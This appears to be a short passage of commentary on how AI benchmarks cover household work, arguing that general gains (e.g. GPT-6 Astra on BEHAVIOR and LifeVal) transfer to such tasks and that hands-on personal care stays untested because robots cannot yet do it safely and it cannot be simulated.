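Progress on household tasks need not be slow just because developers neglect them in testing. GPT-6 Astra's results in the BEHAVIOR contest and the rising scores on LifeVal both owe a lot to general improvements, such as better use of computers and web browsers. If most gains carry over like this, the choice of test tasks matters less than it seems. It would matter more for skills that office work rarely requires, such as remembering a family's habits over several years.

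Hands-on care is the gap that wages and exposure measures explain least. Home care agencies employ many people to wash and dress frail adults, so a machine that could do this work would save a very large amount in wages. Paid care is also counted in GDP and in every exposure index. Hands-on care is still missing from the tests because robots can't yet do it safely and researchers can't simulate the person being washed. Counting unpaid family care would not remove either obstacle.
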